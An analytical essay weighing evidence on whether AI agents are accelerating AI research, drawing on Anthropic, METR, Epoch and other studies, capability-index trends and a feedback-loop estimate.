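Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

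Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52× gain should not be read as a real-world training speedup. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The task is also pure optimisation, since the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance. The results do show that newer models are much better at this kind of work, because every model gets the same test.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the starting code was already good. The models began from the record of March 2026, the 78th in the series, and could spend up to $10,000 on computation. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors' time costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, so $10,000 would pay for about 4%. The training software at a leading AI company is probably more like the speedrun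 than like Anthropic's test, because skilled engineers have already spent years improving it.

### Research with and without a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested AI agents on a broader task. The agents proposed new training methods and data to try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measured. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

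The agents' best methods beat those devised by 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The people had to produce a method in one shot, though, while the agents searched for ways to raise known scores. The agents were again optimising, this time by choosing how to train a model instead of how to make code faster.

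An earlier Anthropic project had a similar result. It tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored each method by how much of the gap between the worst and best possible supervision it closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

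Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but this is the most direct independent test of whether agents can do the part of research that leads to new ideas.

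Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is mixed in the same way. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and had various models propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared the proposals with the researchers' choices. It rated Mythos Preview's proposal higher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

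Cunningham and colleagues explain this pattern by suggesting that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as when making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as when designing a new kind of network. The transformer took many resources to check because much of its advantage appeared only in large training runs. They add that an AI system used to raise scores on a narrow test might still come across a broader discovery, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

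An OpenAI model produced a proof that lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25, which is the main counterexample to the idea that AI can only refine known methods. The proof's approach was a large new idea, though it saves no computation on matrices of practical size. The result also comes from a field where people or a proof-checking program can confirm an answer without training a model.

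### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated with people (AL3 or above) on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach AL5 on any of it.

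*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The index is therefore self-reported, and it relies on Claude models to assess Claude's own role in the work.

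It also measures who does the work, not how quickly discoveries arrive, so a task can move from AL3 to AL4 without getting much faster. If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it.

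Other company figures have the same limitation. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents do research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

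OpenAI's use of AI has risen just as steeply. In a company chart reproduced in Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, $600 would pay for four hours of a person's time. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies presumably wouldn't spend so much on tools they found useless, but spending is an input to research, and discoveries may not have grown nearly as fast.

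The closest thing to a measure of output is a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated smaller gains for themselves, from 1.4× to 2×.

In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress due to AI. Individual researchers could still have made large gains. If labour has a weight of one third in research, in line with its share of costs, quadrupling labour raises the pace by only about 1.6×. Code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff have more new ideas than the company can pursue.

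### A steady capabilities index

If AI had greatly accelerated research, newer models should be improving faster than the earlier trend. The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Epoch thinks a faster trend began in early 2024. AI research agents can hardly explain that change, because Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code a year later.

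The index has risen steadily since. According to Epoch, the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows little sign of a further acceleration as companies began relying heavily on agents.

A steady rise in the index still means that models are improving exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope at which each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. With software improving 3× a year and training compute growing 4.5×, the index should rise by about 17 points a year, close to what Epoch has observed. If AI had doubled the pace of software progress, from 3× a year to 9×, the index should have risen by about 24 points a year.

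This argument isn't conclusive, because growth in training compute may have slowed while software sped up. Ideas may also have become harder to find, in which case AI could have kept progress from slowing without making it faster. And a model takes months to train and release, so the latest scores may not yet reflect the surge in agent use during the summer of 2026.

People have therefore drawn opposite conclusions about the same period. In September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI both said that progress had sped up. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was starting to happen across the industry. Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that the rate of progress had not kept rising. Amodei and OpenAI can see internal results that Naam can't, but they also have a commercial interest in presenting their products as powerful.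 That interest alone doesn't explain Amodei's statement, which came in an essay that called for slower development.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* bases its case for acceleration on a single model, Mythos Preview. It estimates that the model scored so far above the earlier trend on the capabilities index that Anthropic appeared to have made at least half a year's progress in two months. The scores were Anthropic's own, and one model can beat a trend for reasons that don't last. Todd says an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain one result on agentic tasks, in which an AI takes many steps by itself. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

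Anthropic also cites the length of tasks that AI can complete, which it says now doubles roughly every four months instead of every seven. But the examples it gives do not show a continuing acceleration. The length of tasks its models could complete rose about 22-fold in a year, from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half, and then eightfold the next year, to 12 hours.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

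AI could be speeding up research without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was strengthening but still too weak to cause one. They put the gain in research productivity at about 9% per index point, below the required 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. To meet the requirement, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by spreading the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8.

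The requirement depends heavily on how fast software improves. The 15% figure assumes a rate of 3× a year, which makes r equal to 1. With Ho's best guess of 10× a year, r is about 2.1 and the requirement falls below 9%.

| Software progress a year | Gain needed per index point | Expected rise in the index per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15% | 17 points |
| 10× | 7% | 25 points |

On the second row, a self-sustaining acceleration would already be possible. But the index would then rise about 25 points a year if training compute grew 4.5×, much faster than it has actually risen. The estimated gain of 9% is also on the high side, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and applies only to people's own output. If labour has a weight of one third, the gain is about 3% per point, which is too small for a self-sustaining acceleration on either row.

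So the conclusion that the feedback is still too weak looks reasonable for the period as a whole, but less secure for the most recent models. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and if most of the benefit came from the last few points, the current gain per point could be much higher. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their analysis.

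The feedback may also work mainly through small gains. Anthropic writes that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the transformer and mixture of experts, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company says Claude now excels at that kind of work. If so, automation should first produce more small gains, which could add up to fast progress even if large innovations continue to arrive at a rate of about 0.4 a year.

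No company publishes a count of its large and small discoveries that would test whether AI has raised the rate of discovery. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds too little evidence to measure or forecast automated AI research, and almost all of that evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computation, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. A record of the size of each advance would also show whether AI is producing more threefold gains or only more small ones.
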